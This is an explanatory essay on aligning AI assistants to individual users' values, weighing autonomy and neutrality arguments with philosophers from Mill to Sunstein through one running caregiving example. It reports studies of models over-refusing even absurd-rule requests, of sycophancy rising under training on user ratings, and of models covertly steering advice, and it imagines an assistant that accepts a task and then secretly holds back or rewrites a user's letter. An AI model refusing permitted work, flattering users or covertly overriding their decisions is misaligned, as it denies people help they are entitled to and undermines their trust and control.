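# Aligning AI assistants to each user's own values: the arguments from autonomy and usefulness

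## What does it mean to align an AI assistant to one person?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are programs that answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language. Each runs on a large language model, a neural network trained on a vast amount of text to predict how a passage continues. Predicting text well is not enough to make a model a good assistant, so developers train it further until it behaves as they want. This is called alignment. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, gives the common definition of alignment as making an AI's goals, values and behaviour consistent with what its creators or operators intend. Scientists cannot yet say what goals or values, if any, today's systems have, so in practice most research aims only to get AI to behave as intended.

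That leaves open whose intentions count and what the behaviour should match. Ana, for example, is 45 and has a well-paid job. Her father can no longer manage alone, and she asks an assistant whether she should resign to care for him. In 2020 the philosopher Iason Gabriel distinguished several possible targets of alignment, which *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) lists as instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values. An answer can match one of these and not another. Ana's instruction is the question she typed. Her intention may be something else; perhaps she has already decided and wants help telling her employer. Her preferences are how she ranks the options, which she can state or others can infer from her choices. Her interests are what would in fact be good for her. Her values are what she considers important and uses to settle trade-offs, such as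 between her income and her father's comfort.

### One standard for all users

Developers have mostly aligned assistants to people in general. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, paid raters compare answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. Developers also write down the conduct they want, and the larger ones publish these documents as "specifications" or "constitutions". The result is a shared standard, one set of values and rules that the assistant applies to all users. This standard includes the assistant's defaults, which are what it does when the user hasn't specified otherwise.

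Such a standard can come from very few people. In *Personalisation within bounds*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) found that projects of this kind typically relied on fewer than 100 raters, most of them in the United States. In one OpenAI dataset from the early 2020s, five contractors supplied half of the comparisons, and in an Anthropic dataset from the same period, about twenty workers supplied 80%. Kirk and colleagues called this the "tyranny of the crowdworker" and argued that it is already a haphazard form of personalisation, since the model fits particular individuals who happen not to be its users.

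A larger and more representative panel would not remove the difficulty. In *A Survey on Personalized Alignment*, Guan, Wu and colleagues (2025) express the target of such training as an average. For any question, the probability of giving a certain answer is the mean, over all users, of the probability that would suit each of them. If half of all users want two sentences on a question like Ana's and the other half want two pages, a model that matches this average perfectly will give each person the wrong length half the time.

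### Adding the user to the formula

Personal alignment means adapting an assistant's behaviour to the individual user's own values, circumstances and style. The usual formal definition comes from Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, of large language models. A language model writes one word (or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every word that could come next, given the words so far:

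p(next word | earlier words)

The vertical bar reads "given". Multiplying these probabilities along a passage gives the probability of the whole passage. Under personal alignment the model conditions each step on one more thing:

p(next word | earlier words, user)

"User" here means whatever information the system holds about the person. Suppose the reply to Ana so far reads "Before you resign,". With no information about her, the model might give "talk" a probability of 30% and "ask" 10%. If the system has recorded that her employer offers carers' leave, "ask" might rise to 50%, because the sentence can now continue with advice to ask for it. Shifts like this at every word add up to a different answer.

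The definition does not specify what the information is, how the system got it, or whether the change benefits the user. Kirk and her co-authors do not claim that the user would endorse the result on reflection. The formula also does not require a new mechanism. Commercial assistants mostly place a description of the user in the text that the model reads before the conversation starts, so the "user" term is often just more earlier words.

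Personal alignment excludes simply choosing among ready-made models. Kirk and colleagues call it "adaptive not selective" and compare it to tailoring. An off-the-rack suit may fit well enough, especially on somebody of average build, while a bespoke one is made to fit the wearer. If Ana picks a model that a religious organisation has built for its members, she has selected a model, and it will treat her as it treats every other member. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, simulated a hybrid that adapts to the user without tailoring any single response. It collects ready-made responses from ten models and serves the one that best matches the user's tastes. People were predicted to prefer its response to that of the single best model 65% of the time, compared with 54% for a system that considered only the question.

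### Style, circumstances and values

An assistant can adapt to a user in three respects, and much confusion comes from conflating them. Style is how it delivers an answer, such as the length, tone and format. Circumstances are facts about the user that change which answer is right for them, such as health, budget or jurisdiction. Values are the commitments by which the user settles trade-offs. The division goes back to Kirk and colleagues in 2023, who distinguished preference, knowledge and value personalisation.

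An assistant with no information about Ana might write six paragraphs. It would list the loss of salary and pension, the option of paid home help, and the strain on carers. It would then suggest seeing a financial adviser and end by telling her that the choice is hers.

Suppose the assistant now adapts to her style. She likes short, blunt answers, so it gives the same advice in four sentences instead of six paragraphs and puts the pension first.

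Adapting to her circumstances changes the advice. Suppose she has eleven years left on a mortgage, a brother who lives ten minutes from their father, and a legal right to several months of unpaid leave. The assistant should then advise her to take the leave before she considers resigning, and to agree with her brother on who can cover which days. Anyone who knew these facts would see that the generic answer was worse, whatever they thought about duty to parents.

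Ana's values change what the answer treats as a drawback. Suppose she believes that a daughter owes her father this care and that a career is there to make such things possible. The assistant would then take the caring as given and help her do it without going broke. Another woman with the same mortgage and the same brother might believe that adults should not give up their working lives for their parents, and that her father would say so himself. For her, the assistant would start from professional care and ask how much of her own time she wants to add. The recommendations differ even though the facts are the same. In practice, circumstances and values are harder to separate, since Ana's religion, if she has one, is both a fact about her and a source of what she cares about.

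Two examples from Guan and colleagues show how far this can go. When asked about gene editing, their ideal assistant gives one user clinical data and another a comparison with an eraser that corrects mistakes in a recipe. When asked what happens after death, it gives one user the biology of brain death and another the comfort of Christian scripture. The survey presents both pairs as adaptation within the same limits of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. But the second pair is much harder to defend as merely tailoring an answer to the user, because the answers about death make different claims, whereas the gene-editing answers differ in depth and manner and could both be true.

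### How the assistant gets its information

Users knowingly give explicit signals when they write instructions, change settings or rate answers. The system infers implicit signals from conversation, for example by guessing from Ana's phrasing that she is anxious, or from her questions that she is devout.

Explicit preferences are easy to compute with. Guan and colleagues represent a user as a list of numbers between −1 and 1, one for each feature an answer can have, and rate each candidate answer on the same features. Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives the user's score for that answer. If Ana's preferences are 0.8 for brevity and −0.2 for reassurance, an answer rated 0.9 for brevity and 0.1 for reassurance scores 0.70. A long, soothing answer, rated 0.2 and 0.9, scores −0.02. But a user's numbers are hard to obtain, because people seldom spell out what they want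 and often cannot. Most research also treats the numbers as fixed, although someone who wants a brief answer about a recipe may want a patient one about a dying parent.

Products have therefore moved towards inference. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a product announcement from June 2026, describes this change in ChatGPT. The memory feature of April 2024 kept notes mainly when a user gave a strong cue, such as asking it to remember a trip. From April 2025, a background process also compiled a picture of the user from past chats, and the 2026 version builds the whole memory this way. Users can read a summary and correct it.

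People are less comfortable with an assistant that infers things about them than with one that relies on what they choose to tell it. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 530 people from 52 countries to rate six ways of personalising an assistant. Methods that rely on what users deliberately tell the system averaged 74.2 out of 100 for acceptability, against 52.5 for methods that rely on inference. Chat history scored in between. Participants found it useful but marked it down on autonomy, a person's capacity and standing to run their own life by their own judgement.

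### How developers do it

The easiest method keeps the same model for everybody and puts instructions in the prompt, the text that the model reads before it replies. Ana can write "be brief" herself, or the company can insert a profile of her that she never sees.

Memory extends this across conversations. A model's prompt preserves information exactly, but only until the session ends, so the system stores notes and puts the relevant ones back into the prompt next time. *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (2026) gives an everyday test of success: a user who says on Monday that she can't stand jazz should not get a jazz playlist on Friday.

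Activation steering changes a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Researchers run the model on examples that show a trait and on examples that show the opposite, and take the average difference between the activations. They then add a multiple of that difference to the activations while the model is writing, which pushes the output towards the trait. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) applied this method to 50 behaviours at a single layer of a small open model, without changing the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training).

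Further training changes the model's weights or adds new ones. A full copy of a model for each user would cost far too much, so developers share most of the model between users and train a small component for each person. For PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues trained one model, together with a short code for each participant, on ratings the participants had given two years earlier. Each code is as long as ten words or word pieces, and the system places it before that person's prompts. Such a code can capture tastes that the user never put into words. However, it requires ratings from each user, and with too few of them the training fits chance patterns in the data. Ana also cannot read her code as she can a memory summary.

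### Benefits, risks and limits

Kirk and colleagues published the standard list of personal alignment's possible benefits and risks in 2024, when ChatGPT's memory was new, as a revision of their 2023 list. They set the benefits against the risks because the two often have the same cause. For example, if an assistant is useful enough to rely on, people may rely on it too much.

| Level | Possible benefit | Possible risk |
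|---|---|---|
| Individual | Efficiency: fewer attempts to get a result | Effort: users do unpaid work giving feedback |
| Individual | Usefulness: answers meet the person's needs | Dependency: over-reliance and excessive use |
| Individual | Respect for values: room for different ethical outlooks | Bias reinforcement: the user's existing views come back amplified |
| Individual | Autonomy: control over how the assistant behaves | Profiling: the system sorts people into types without their consent |
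| Individual | Empathy and companionship | Anthropomorphism: unhealthy attachment to a machine |
| Individual | | Privacy: companies collect more personal data |
| Society | Inclusion of people whom current systems serve badly | Unequal access to the benefits |
| Society | Diversity: no single worldview takes priority | Polarisation and echo chambers |
| Society | Wider participation in shaping AI | Malicious use, such as tailored fraud |
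| Society | Higher productivity | Loss of jobs |
| Society | | Environmental costs |

The list isn't ranked by likelihood or severity, and much of it rests on analogy with social media and recommender systems. Researchers have since begun to test it in trials. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a model about their relationships on five consecutive days. The model had summaries of earlier chats for some people, a profile from a questionnaire for others, and no personal information for the rest. Neither personalised version made people feel closer to the model, or accept more impossible suggestions from it, than the plain one did. The rate at which people revealed personal details, counted from their messages, grew faster when the model had a memory of earlier chats, though they did not report revealing more. Five days is too short to show much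 about dependency, and a trial of individuals cannot detect polarisation.

PRISM-X, which bears on bias reinforcement, found that training on people's ratings increased sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. But it found the increase across two models taken together, one tuned to each individual and one tuned on everybody's pooled ratings, so the cause may be training on approval in general, rather than tuning to individuals.

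Nobody in this literature proposes unlimited adaptation. Kirk and colleagues describe three layers, each limiting the one below it. The law forbids some outputs to everyone, such as incitement to genocide. Within the law, each company sets its own limits, so one might allow an assistant with far-left or far-right views and another might not. The user decides the rest. In this model, personal alignment always happens within a shared standard, and the practical dispute is over how much that standard should decide. Ana's question comes nowhere near the legal limit, so the company decides whether her assistant may reason from her view of a daughter's duty.

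### The arguments in brief

There are three arguments for allowing it. The argument from self-determination is that Ana has the right to run her own life, so an assistant should help her decide by her own values and avoid paternalism, which means overriding or steering her choices for her own good. The argument from neutrality is that a company whose product advises people with many different ideas of a good life should not favour one of those ideas. The argument from helpfulness is that people want different things from an answer, so an answer that fits the person is more useful to them.

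The main replies accept that people differ but dispute that an assistant should aim at a user's current values. One is that these values are unstable. What Ana says about duty in March may not hold in June, or may depend on how someone worded the question. Another is that they are unreflective, so an assistant should serve her idealised preferences, meaning what she would want if she were better informed, calmer or more consistent. The last is that they are too easily influenced, so an assistant that talks with Ana every day may end up serving values it helped to form. The *Singapore Consensus* counts these problems as unsolved, since researchers have no settled way to define a user's true goals when preferences are "malleable, constructed, or incomplete".

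## Does respect for self-determination support serving each user's own values?

Philosophers developed the idea of a right to run one's own life mainly with governments in mind. The argument from self-determination applies it to how AI assistants treat their users. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic appeal to users' autonomy in their published rules. The full argument has five steps.

1. A competent adult has the final say over decisions that mainly concern their own life.
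2. Having the final say includes settling those decisions by one's own values, even if other people think the values mistaken.
3. Anyone who overrides or steers such a decision for the person's own good, without their consent, acts paternalistically and fails to respect their authority.
4. An assistant that helps with such a decision only on its developer's view of what is good for the person overrides or steers the decision.
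5. So an assistant should help with such decisions on the person's own terms.

If the argument works, Ana's assistant should plan around her own view of what a daughter owes her father. The first three steps have a long history and able critics. The fourth is the weakest, because it isn't obvious that declining to help with a decision interferes with it.

### Why the person has the final say

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may coerce a competent adult only to prevent harm to others, and that the person's own good "is not a sufficient warrant". He applied this to the pressure of public opinion as well as the law, so the principle has some bearing on private companies. He excluded children and societies he considered backward.

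Mill defended the principle by its consequences rather than by appeal to an abstract right. He argued that ordinary people know their own feelings and circumstances far better than any outsider can. Outsiders have to rely on general presumptions, which may be wrong and, even when right, are easy to misapply to a particular person. A shared standard for assistants consists largely of such presumptions. Advice against giving up a secure job to become a carer, for example, might be good for most users but bad for Ana. Mill also argued that judgement improves only with use, so people need the freedom to make foolish choices.

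Neither consideration holds in every case. An assistant with Ana's pension records, for example, might predict the results of resigning better than she can. The American philosopher Joel Feinberg wanted a foundation for self-determination that did not depend on who knows best. In *Autonomy, Sovereignty, and Privacy* (1983), he compared a person to a sovereign state. A single foreign fishing boat in a country's waters infringes its sovereignty, just as a squadron of jets over its capital does, and the boat's owners cannot excuse the intrusion as small and convenient. A person's territory includes their body, privacy and property, as well as critical life decisions such as which career to enter and whether to marry, so it clearly covers Ana's decision about resigning.

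Feinberg saw four ways to relate a person's right to decide to that person's good. The right may be only a means to the good, it may always coincide with it, it may take priority over it, or the two may need weighing case by case. He favoured priority, holding that people are entitled to make even rash choices because their lives are their own. On this view, users keep the right to decide even when an assistant would reliably choose better for them. If the right were only a means to their good, they would lose it in those cases, which may become more common as software improves. Richard Arneson (2005), in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, argued that Feinberg's case against overriding voluntary choices fails.

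### Declining to help and interfering

A neighbour who declines to help Ana write a resignation letter has not stopped her from resigning. Mill likewise treated questions about helping people as separate from questions about restraining them. He allowed individuals to withhold "optional good offices" from somebody whose way of life they dislike, as long as the help would not have improved that person. Similarly, on Feinberg's account, someone who wants to be sterilised has a right that the state not forbid it and a right to the operation if "the surgeon is willing", but no right to make an unwilling surgeon operate.

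So a law banning assistants from helping people resign would infringe Ana's authority over her life, but a company would not seem to infringe it by leaving that help out of its product.

The usual definition of paternalism gives the same result. Gerald Dworkin sets it out in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*'s *Paternalism*. One person acts paternalistically towards another by doing or omitting something if three conditions hold:

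- the act or omission interferes with the other's liberty or autonomy;
- the other has not consented;
- the only motive is a belief that it will improve the other's welfare or otherwise promote their interests, values or good.

Dworkin tests the first condition on a father who doubts that one of his children can manage money. He leaves that child's share to a sibling, with instructions to spend it for the first child's benefit. His motive is entirely paternalistic, but the child had no legal claim to the money, so it is hard to say what he has interfered with. The case looks much the same when an assistant won't draft Ana's letter because she might regret it. Some definitions are broader. The one in *Internal and External Paternalism* covers interference with a person's decision-making, and acts that are merely indifferent to the person's values, but something must still count as interference.

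### When a refusal comes close to interference

A neighbour helps occasionally, whereas many people now use an assistant for their letters, forms and planning. Mill, writing about marriage and contracts, argues that someone who by promise or conduct has encouraged another person to rely on them, and to stake part of their plans on it, takes on obligations that "may possibly be overruled, but cannot be ignored". His argument also fits AI companies, which work hard to encourage such reliance. A company that has invited Ana to run her household through its assistant is less free than the neighbour to withdraw when it disapproves. It owes her at least predictable help and notice of what it won't do.

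Joseph Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) supports a stronger duty. Raz describes autonomous people as part authors of their own lives, which requires the mental abilities to form and pursue plans, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation. Someone with no decent options is not autonomous even if nobody interferes with them, so respect for autonomy can require others to provide options. But Raz also held that autonomy has value only in the pursuit of worthwhile options. Somebody then has to judge which options are worthwhile, and a defender of personal alignment wants to avoid giving the developer that role.

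A patient refused by one surgeon can try another, but if the few companies that supply AI assistants have similar rules, a kind of help can become unavailable altogether. El Touny (2026), in *Silenced by Design*, argues that refusal is a site of power shaped by institutional risk management, not a neutral safeguard. *Blind Refusal* (2026) tested 18 models on 1,290 researcher-written requests for help with getting round a rule. According to the researchers' summary in the newsletter *Philosophy of Computing*, the models overwhelmingly refused, even when the rule was absurd or the authority behind it had no valid claim to obedience, and tended to suggest official channels instead. Refusing out of deference to rules is not paternalistic, because the motive is not the user's good, but the study shows how alike different models' refusals can be. How much this matters depends on what the user can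 do without an assistant. Ana can write a resignation letter by herself in ten minutes, but someone appealing against a benefits decision in a language they barely read would find it much harder to manage alone.

A refusal can also be insulting. The philosopher Jonathan Quong holds that acting on a low opinion of someone's ability to run their own life denies them equal moral status. A refusal based on such an opinion could therefore be wrong even if it restricts nothing. However, Van der Rijt, Coelho Mollo and Vaassen (2025), in *AI Mimicry and Human Dignity*, argue that chatbots lack the moral and rational capacities that genuine respect requires. If so, chatbots presumably can't show disrespect either, and any insult comes from the people who wrote their rules.

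General rules also insult people less than individual judgements do, which is part of the case for state paternalism in *Paternalism at a Distance* (2024). This is a difficulty for personal alignment, because an assistant that adapts to Ana's values avoids one insult but adds another if it also adapts to her supposed weaknesses. An assistant that won't discuss resignation with anybody implies nothing about her. But if it infers from her chats that she is too anxious to decide, and becomes evasive only with her, it singles her out.

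Jonathan Parry's account of why paternalism is wrong, summarised in the LSE's *Why Paternalism Is Wrong (When It Is Wrong)* (2026), does not depend on paternalism being insulting. Parry proposes that each of us has a right to control how others use our good to justify their actions, much as we control the use of our property. On this view, a company that invokes Ana's good without her permission is using something that belongs to her. But a company needs no special justification for leaving out an optional service, so the right seems to matter most when the assistant does something that requires one, such as deceiving her.

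These replies make refusal harder to defend, but they don't show that refusal is interference. A weaker version of the fourth step still holds. When people depend on an assistant, its developer needs a better reason to refuse than an opinion about what is good for them.

### Five ways to go against a user's wishes

Assistants can do more than comply or refuse, though debate about them often overlooks this. *Adaptive Capitulation* (2026), a paper on how language models respond to vulnerable users, criticises current alignment methods for treating these as the only two options, which leaves the responses in between largely unspecified. At least five kinds of conduct need to be considered separately.

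**Warning.** The assistant tells Ana that resigning will shrink her pension and put her mortgage at risk, then writes the letter. This is not paternalism. Dworkin points out that a warning on a cigarette packet does not interfere with any smoker's liberty. Mill would even let the state require warning labels on poisons, since a buyer "cannot wish not to know" that the contents are dangerous. He also thought that people may press advice on someone who has not asked for it. In practice, though, repeating the warning every time Ana mentions her father would irritate her and tell her nothing new.

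**Refusing.** The assistant openly declines to write Ana's letter because it predicts that she will regret it. The motive is paternalistic, but whether the refusal itself is paternalistic depends on what Ana has a claim to. Refusal is most clearly paternalistic when the assistant controls something that belongs to the user. *Fiduciary AI for the Future of Brain-Technology Interactions* (2025) describes a hypothetical AI that manages a person's brain data and refuses to share them with a recipient it distrusts, although the person has decided that the benefits outweigh the risks. This goes beyond refusing a favour, because the data belong to the person. Similarly, an assistant in charge of Ana's email account might refuse to send a letter she has already written.

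**Withholding information.** Ana asks what financial support she could get as a full-time carer, and the assistant leaves out a benefit because it might tempt her to quit. Dworkin considers it clear interference to withhold information that a person has a right to have. Ana plausibly has that right, since she asked directly and will treat the answer as complete. Leaving something out because she likes short answers would not be the same kind of interference. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) proposes holding assistants to the duties of a loyal adviser. Such an assistant could refuse to carry out egregious acts but still tell users things that might harm them, for instance about vaping.

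**Steering by presentation.** Every sentence of the answer is true, but the answer lists paid home help first, with its advantages, and resignation last, with six drawbacks. Presentation affects choices even when the facts are identical. In Dworkin's example, patients are more likely to choose an operation when they hear that 90% survive it than when they hear that 10% die. An answer has to come in some order, so an assistant cannot avoid all influence of this kind. Dworkin considers a narrower test, under which an influence limits autonomy if the person would reject it on learning of it and it would then stop working. By this test, putting money first because Ana asked about money does not limit her autonomy, but putting it first to discourage her from resigning probably does. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) reports that language models covertly steer advice towards their own opinions.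 This is not paternalism if nobody intends it for the user's good, but it still displaces the user's judgement.

**Disobeying.** Ana tells the assistant to send the letter. It agrees, then holds the letter back for a week or rewrites it as a request for leave. This is the clearest case of paternalism among the five, because the assistant accepted the task and then replaced her decision with its own. If it had openly refused, she could have sent the letter herself, but here she doesn't know that she needs to.

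An assistant can respect Ana's authority and still hold her letter for a moment to ask whether she meant to give one day's notice. Mill imagined a man about to cross a bridge that an official knows is unsafe. If there is no time to warn him, the official may seize him, since he does not want to fall into the river. If he might fall but is not certain to, and he is in his right mind, the official may only warn him. Philosophers call this view soft paternalism. It allows interference only to find out whether a person is acting knowingly and voluntarily, and the assistant's question is at most this kind of interference. Hard paternalism would sometimes stop the man even if he knew the bridge was unsafe and meant to cross.

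Respect for autonomy can become overbearing. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues, in a paper summarised in The Living Library's *Choosing Not to Choose*, that people often want to delegate a choice and that insisting they make it themselves may be paternalistic. If Ana had asked for a recommendation, she might reasonably have been annoyed when the generic assistant ended its answer by telling her that the choice was hers. A recommendation based on her values would have been better. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations, describes the opposite failure. Over dozens of messages, users kept asking an assistant whether their spending, dating or career choices were all right. It gave verdicts without referring users back to their own values, and they often adopted its standards. This was hardly paternalism, since they had asked for the verdicts, but it left them with less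 say over their own lives.

### The case for overriding people

Sarah Conly's *Against Autonomy* (2012) argues that respecting people does not require leaving them to their choices. People reason badly in predictable ways, for example by giving too little weight to the future, and so defeat their own aims. Conly sees little respect in letting them do so. She would let the state intervene, for instance by banning cigarettes, if the measure serves the person's own long-term ends, works, does more good than harm, and is the most efficient way to get the result.

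Despite the title of her book, Conly agrees with the defender of personal alignment in accepting people's own ends. Her paternalism is what Dworkin calls weak: it interferes with people's means when these would defeat their ends, whereas strong paternalism also corrects the ends. Suppose Ana wants above all to keep her father at home for as long as he lives, and resigning from her job would use up her savings in eighteen months. Conly would accept Ana's aim but deny that she should have the final say on how to pursue it.

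Conly's argument transfers poorly to assistants, though. Conly was defending public laws, which citizens can read and vote to repeal. An assistant would have to infer one person's deepest aims from her chats and then act on that guess. The demand for efficiency also counts against overriding Ana, because an assistant, unlike a law, can show her the month in which the money runs out. If she understands the figures and still wants to resign, the assistant most likely misunderstood her aims.

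Sunstein prefers to leave every option open. *Choice engines and paternalistic AI* (2024) describes AI systems that help consumers choose when a lack of information or systematic errors would lead them to harm their future selves. Because people care about different things, Sunstein wants these choice engines to be highly personalised and to leave a high degree of freedom. In *Liberal AI* (2026) he argues that they can preserve autonomy and respect dignity while correcting biases. His position supports personal alignment as much as it opposes it, and he disagrees with its stricter defenders about how much steering is acceptable. *Brave New World?* (2025) goes beyond paternalism by suggesting that choice engines might nudge or even require consumers to take account of harm to other people.

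Sunstein himself warns that self-interested companies could use choice engines to exploit the biases they are meant to correct. Mill had a similar worry about people who profit from their advice, though he thought everyone else should be free to recommend anything that people are free to do. A reply to Sunstein, the Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, argues that the greatest danger is a choice engine that works. Mill's point about practice supports this view, because someone whose mistakes a machine always catches gets little exercise in judgement. This is a reason for choice engines to explain mistakes rather than silently correct them, though few people would want to exercise their judgement on every insurance policy they buy.

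### Autonomy that depends on other people

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to start from Feinberg's picture of the person as a sovereign territory. On relational accounts, which Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar brought together in *Relational Autonomy* (2000), people can gain or lose the ability to judge for themselves, and the confidence to act on their judgment, through their relationships with others. On this view, help seems less optional, which gives the fourth step of the argument some of the support that Mill's principle could not.

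The same accounts cast doubt on taking Ana's values as given. Her brother lives ten minutes from their father, yet she is the one thinking of resigning. Perhaps she believes that a daughter owes this care because her family has always expected it of daughters. An assistant that acts on that belief may serve the family's arrangement more than it serves Ana. It can reasonably ask what her brother has offered to do. But if she says that she has thought about this and the duty is hers, an assistant that still won't plan on that basis has moved from weak to strong paternalism. *Positive Alignment* (2026), which argues for AI that actively promotes human flourishing, leaves open when a system may resist a person's stated preferences to promote flourishing, and who has the standing to define flourishing. Whether an assistant should serve idealised preferences is a larger question, but a person's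 upbringing cannot be enough to disqualify her values, because everyone's values are shaped by upbringing.

Relational accounts also bear on when an assistant should step in. *The Intercepted Self* (2025) argues that generative AI increasingly intercepts people's initiatives by anticipating them. An assistant with a good record of Ana's values could produce a full care plan before she has worked out what she wants. Even if every item suited her, the assistant would do more for her autonomy by asking a question or two first. It also cannot replace the people she would otherwise talk to. According to *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models* (2026), chatbots adapt to what users type but cannot reconsider their own conduct in response to reasons, so they do not qualify as proper partners in moral discussion.

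### Holding a user to a resolution

Suppose Ana tells her assistant in March not to write her a resignation letter after a bad weekend until she has talked to her brother. In April, after a bad weekend, she asks for the letter without having talked to him. The assistant has to go against either her earlier instruction or her current request.

Dworkin's original article *Paternalism* (1972) discusses the classic case of Odysseus, who wanted to hear the Sirens, though their song lured sailors to their deaths. He had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to ignore any later order to release him. Dworkin thought the crew could rightly ignore such an order, because Odysseus had wanted to guard against this change of mind. The article makes the same point about a man who knows he breaks his resolutions and asks a friend to turn down his later requests.

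The crew had consent, which by Dworkin's definition rules out paternalism. But people can usually withdraw consent, and if Ana in April cannot, then Ana in March controls her. Mill refused to recognise contracts by which people sell themselves into slavery, because nobody can be "free not to be free". He also doubted that any agreement, except about money, should completely rule out withdrawal, and he cited Wilhelm von Humboldt's view that promises of personal service should bind only for a limited time.

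Those limits suit an assistant well. It should hold Ana to her resolution if the situation is the one she described, the delay is short, and she can end it in a way she chose herself, here by phoning her brother. If her father has had a fall and she writes calmly on a Thursday that she has made up her mind, the March instruction doesn't apply. The stakes are also low, because she can always write the letter without help. An assistant with control of her bank account would need a much clearer instruction before it resisted her.

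A shared standard works badly for such requests. If assistants always follow the latest instruction, nobody can use one to bind themselves in advance, as Odysseus did when he had himself tied to the mast. Assistants that always favour caution will hold people to resolutions they never made. Some philosophers defend limiting a person's autonomy in the short run to protect it in the long run, but without instructions from the user, an assistant could use that reasoning to excuse almost any prudent interference. It therefore needs Ana's own authorisation to resist her in April.

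### Choices within the user's own life

At most, the argument establishes a duty on companies that already offer help with personal decisions. Their assistants should settle the trade-offs in a user's own life by that user's values, and should not refuse, conceal or steer merely because the developer thinks the user would be better off. They may still warn the user and check that she knows what she is doing. The duty does not give users a right to any particular service. The argument also supports relying on values that users state over values that a system infers, since a wrong guess about Ana's sense of duty replaces her judgement with someone else's. Participants in the PRISM-X study may have had a similar concern when they rated the use of chat history lower on autonomy.

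The boundary of a person's own life is hard to draw, because almost every choice affects someone else. Feinberg follows Mill in asking whom a decision directly and primarily affects. He describes a hard-working bachelor who drinks himself into a stupor alone every evening and is fit for work each morning. The habit may sadden his colleagues and set a bad example, but such remote effects do not give other people authority over his evenings. In the same way, the decision to resign is Ana's, even though it will inconvenience her employer and perhaps her brother.

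Ana's values do not settle what should happen in her father's affairs. Mill warned against people who claim the liberty to do as they like "in acting for another", as though the other's affairs were their own. Ana might ask for help persuading her father to sell his house, and want the message to exaggerate how ill he is. Even if she sincerely believes she knows best, he has the final say as long as he is competent. If he is no longer competent, any authority she has over his affairs comes from the law and she holds it for his benefit, so the assistant should ask her what he would have wanted.

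## Can an assistant be neutral between different ways of life?

The argument from autonomy considers each user separately. A company also has to be fair to all its users, and an answer that suits one user may work against another who has a different idea of a good life. Political philosophers have debated a similar problem in government, where liberal neutrality is the view that a state should not favour one conception of a good life over another.

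### Neutrality in political philosophy

The idea of neutrality grew out of religious toleration. People care intensely about religion, and nobody can settle which beliefs are true to everyone's satisfaction, so liberals concluded that the state must not endorse one side. Rudisill, in *The Neutrality of the State and Its Justification in Rawls and Mill*, describes how the same reasoning spread from religion to disagreements about value in general.

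Ronald Dworkin argued in his essay "Liberalism" (1978) that political decisions must, as far as possible, be "independent of any particular conception of the good life". He reasoned that a government fails to treat its citizens as equals if it prefers one conception because officials think it superior or because more people hold it. In *Ronald Dworkin, Religion, and Neutrality*, Koppelman (2014) objects that Dworkin hardly defended this principle, even though it became influential.

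John Rawls developed a more elaborate version in *Political Liberalism* (1993). He held that free people who reason carefully and in good faith will still disagree about religion and morality, so the basic rules of society should rest on values they can share as citizens. A Catholic and an atheist may both support freedom of conscience for different reasons, and Rawls called this kind of agreement an overlapping consensus. The shared values include basic liberties, opportunities and income, which are useful in almost any plan of life.

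"Neutral" can refer to a rule's aim, its justification or its effects. Suppose a school bans all headgear. The ban has a neutral aim if the school did not adopt it to help or burden any way of life. It has a neutral justification if the reason for it, such as letting every pupil see the board, does not depend on a disputed view of how to live. Its effects are not neutral, because it does not leave every way of life equally easy to follow. A Sikh boy who has to remove his turban loses far more than a boy who likes caps.

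Freeman (2020) argues in *Democracy, Religion & Public Reason* that no feasible law or policy has neutral effects, since even liberal freedoms lead some people to abandon their religion. Rawls also gave up on neutral effects and hoped for neutral aims instead. A policy can have a neutral justification without a neutral aim, as when a government promotes one religion purely to keep the peace. Mill's position was roughly the reverse. He wanted people to be free to choose among many plans of life, but he justified this by arguing that self-direction is central to human happiness, a claim some religions deny.

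Suppose a company has its assistant describe the lost income first whenever a user mentions resigning. The aim is neutral if the company only wants to spare people a nasty surprise. The justification is close to neutral, because nearly everyone needs money. But the effect is not neutral if fewer users then leave work to look after their parents, because the rule has made a life of family duty slightly harder to choose.

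### Why a shared standard takes sides

An answer to Ana has to treat one thing as the goal and another as something to give up for it. A shared standard makes that choice the same way for everyone. If it puts income first, it fits users who would do the same, and reversing the order would only change which users it fits. If each user supplies the ranking, the company does not have to choose one. Defenders of personal alignment conclude that an assistant can come closest to neutrality by adapting to each user.

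Critics of liberal neutrality provide some of the best support for this argument, though most did not intend to. Koppelman reviews the usual reasons for wanting a neutral state: there are many good ways to live, officials tend to misjudge which ways are good, and taking sides endangers the peace. Each reason relies on some idea of what is good. Believing that many ways of life are good also doesn't settle whether a particular one is.

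Leaving a moral question aside can also favour one side. Sandel (1994), reviewing Rawls's *Political Liberalism*, cites Stephen Douglas, the American senator who wanted national politics to take no position on the morality of slavery. Sandel asks how Rawls could oppose slavery without relying on a fuller moral view than his theory allows. An assistant that answers every question about ageing parents with pension figures similarly avoids a moral question, though with far less at stake.

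A developer can reply that pension figures belong in a shared standard because, like Rawls's primary goods, they are useful to Ana whatever she believes. This reply works for most questions, but it fails when Ana asks which option to choose, and it provides no basis for deciding what to leave out of a short answer.

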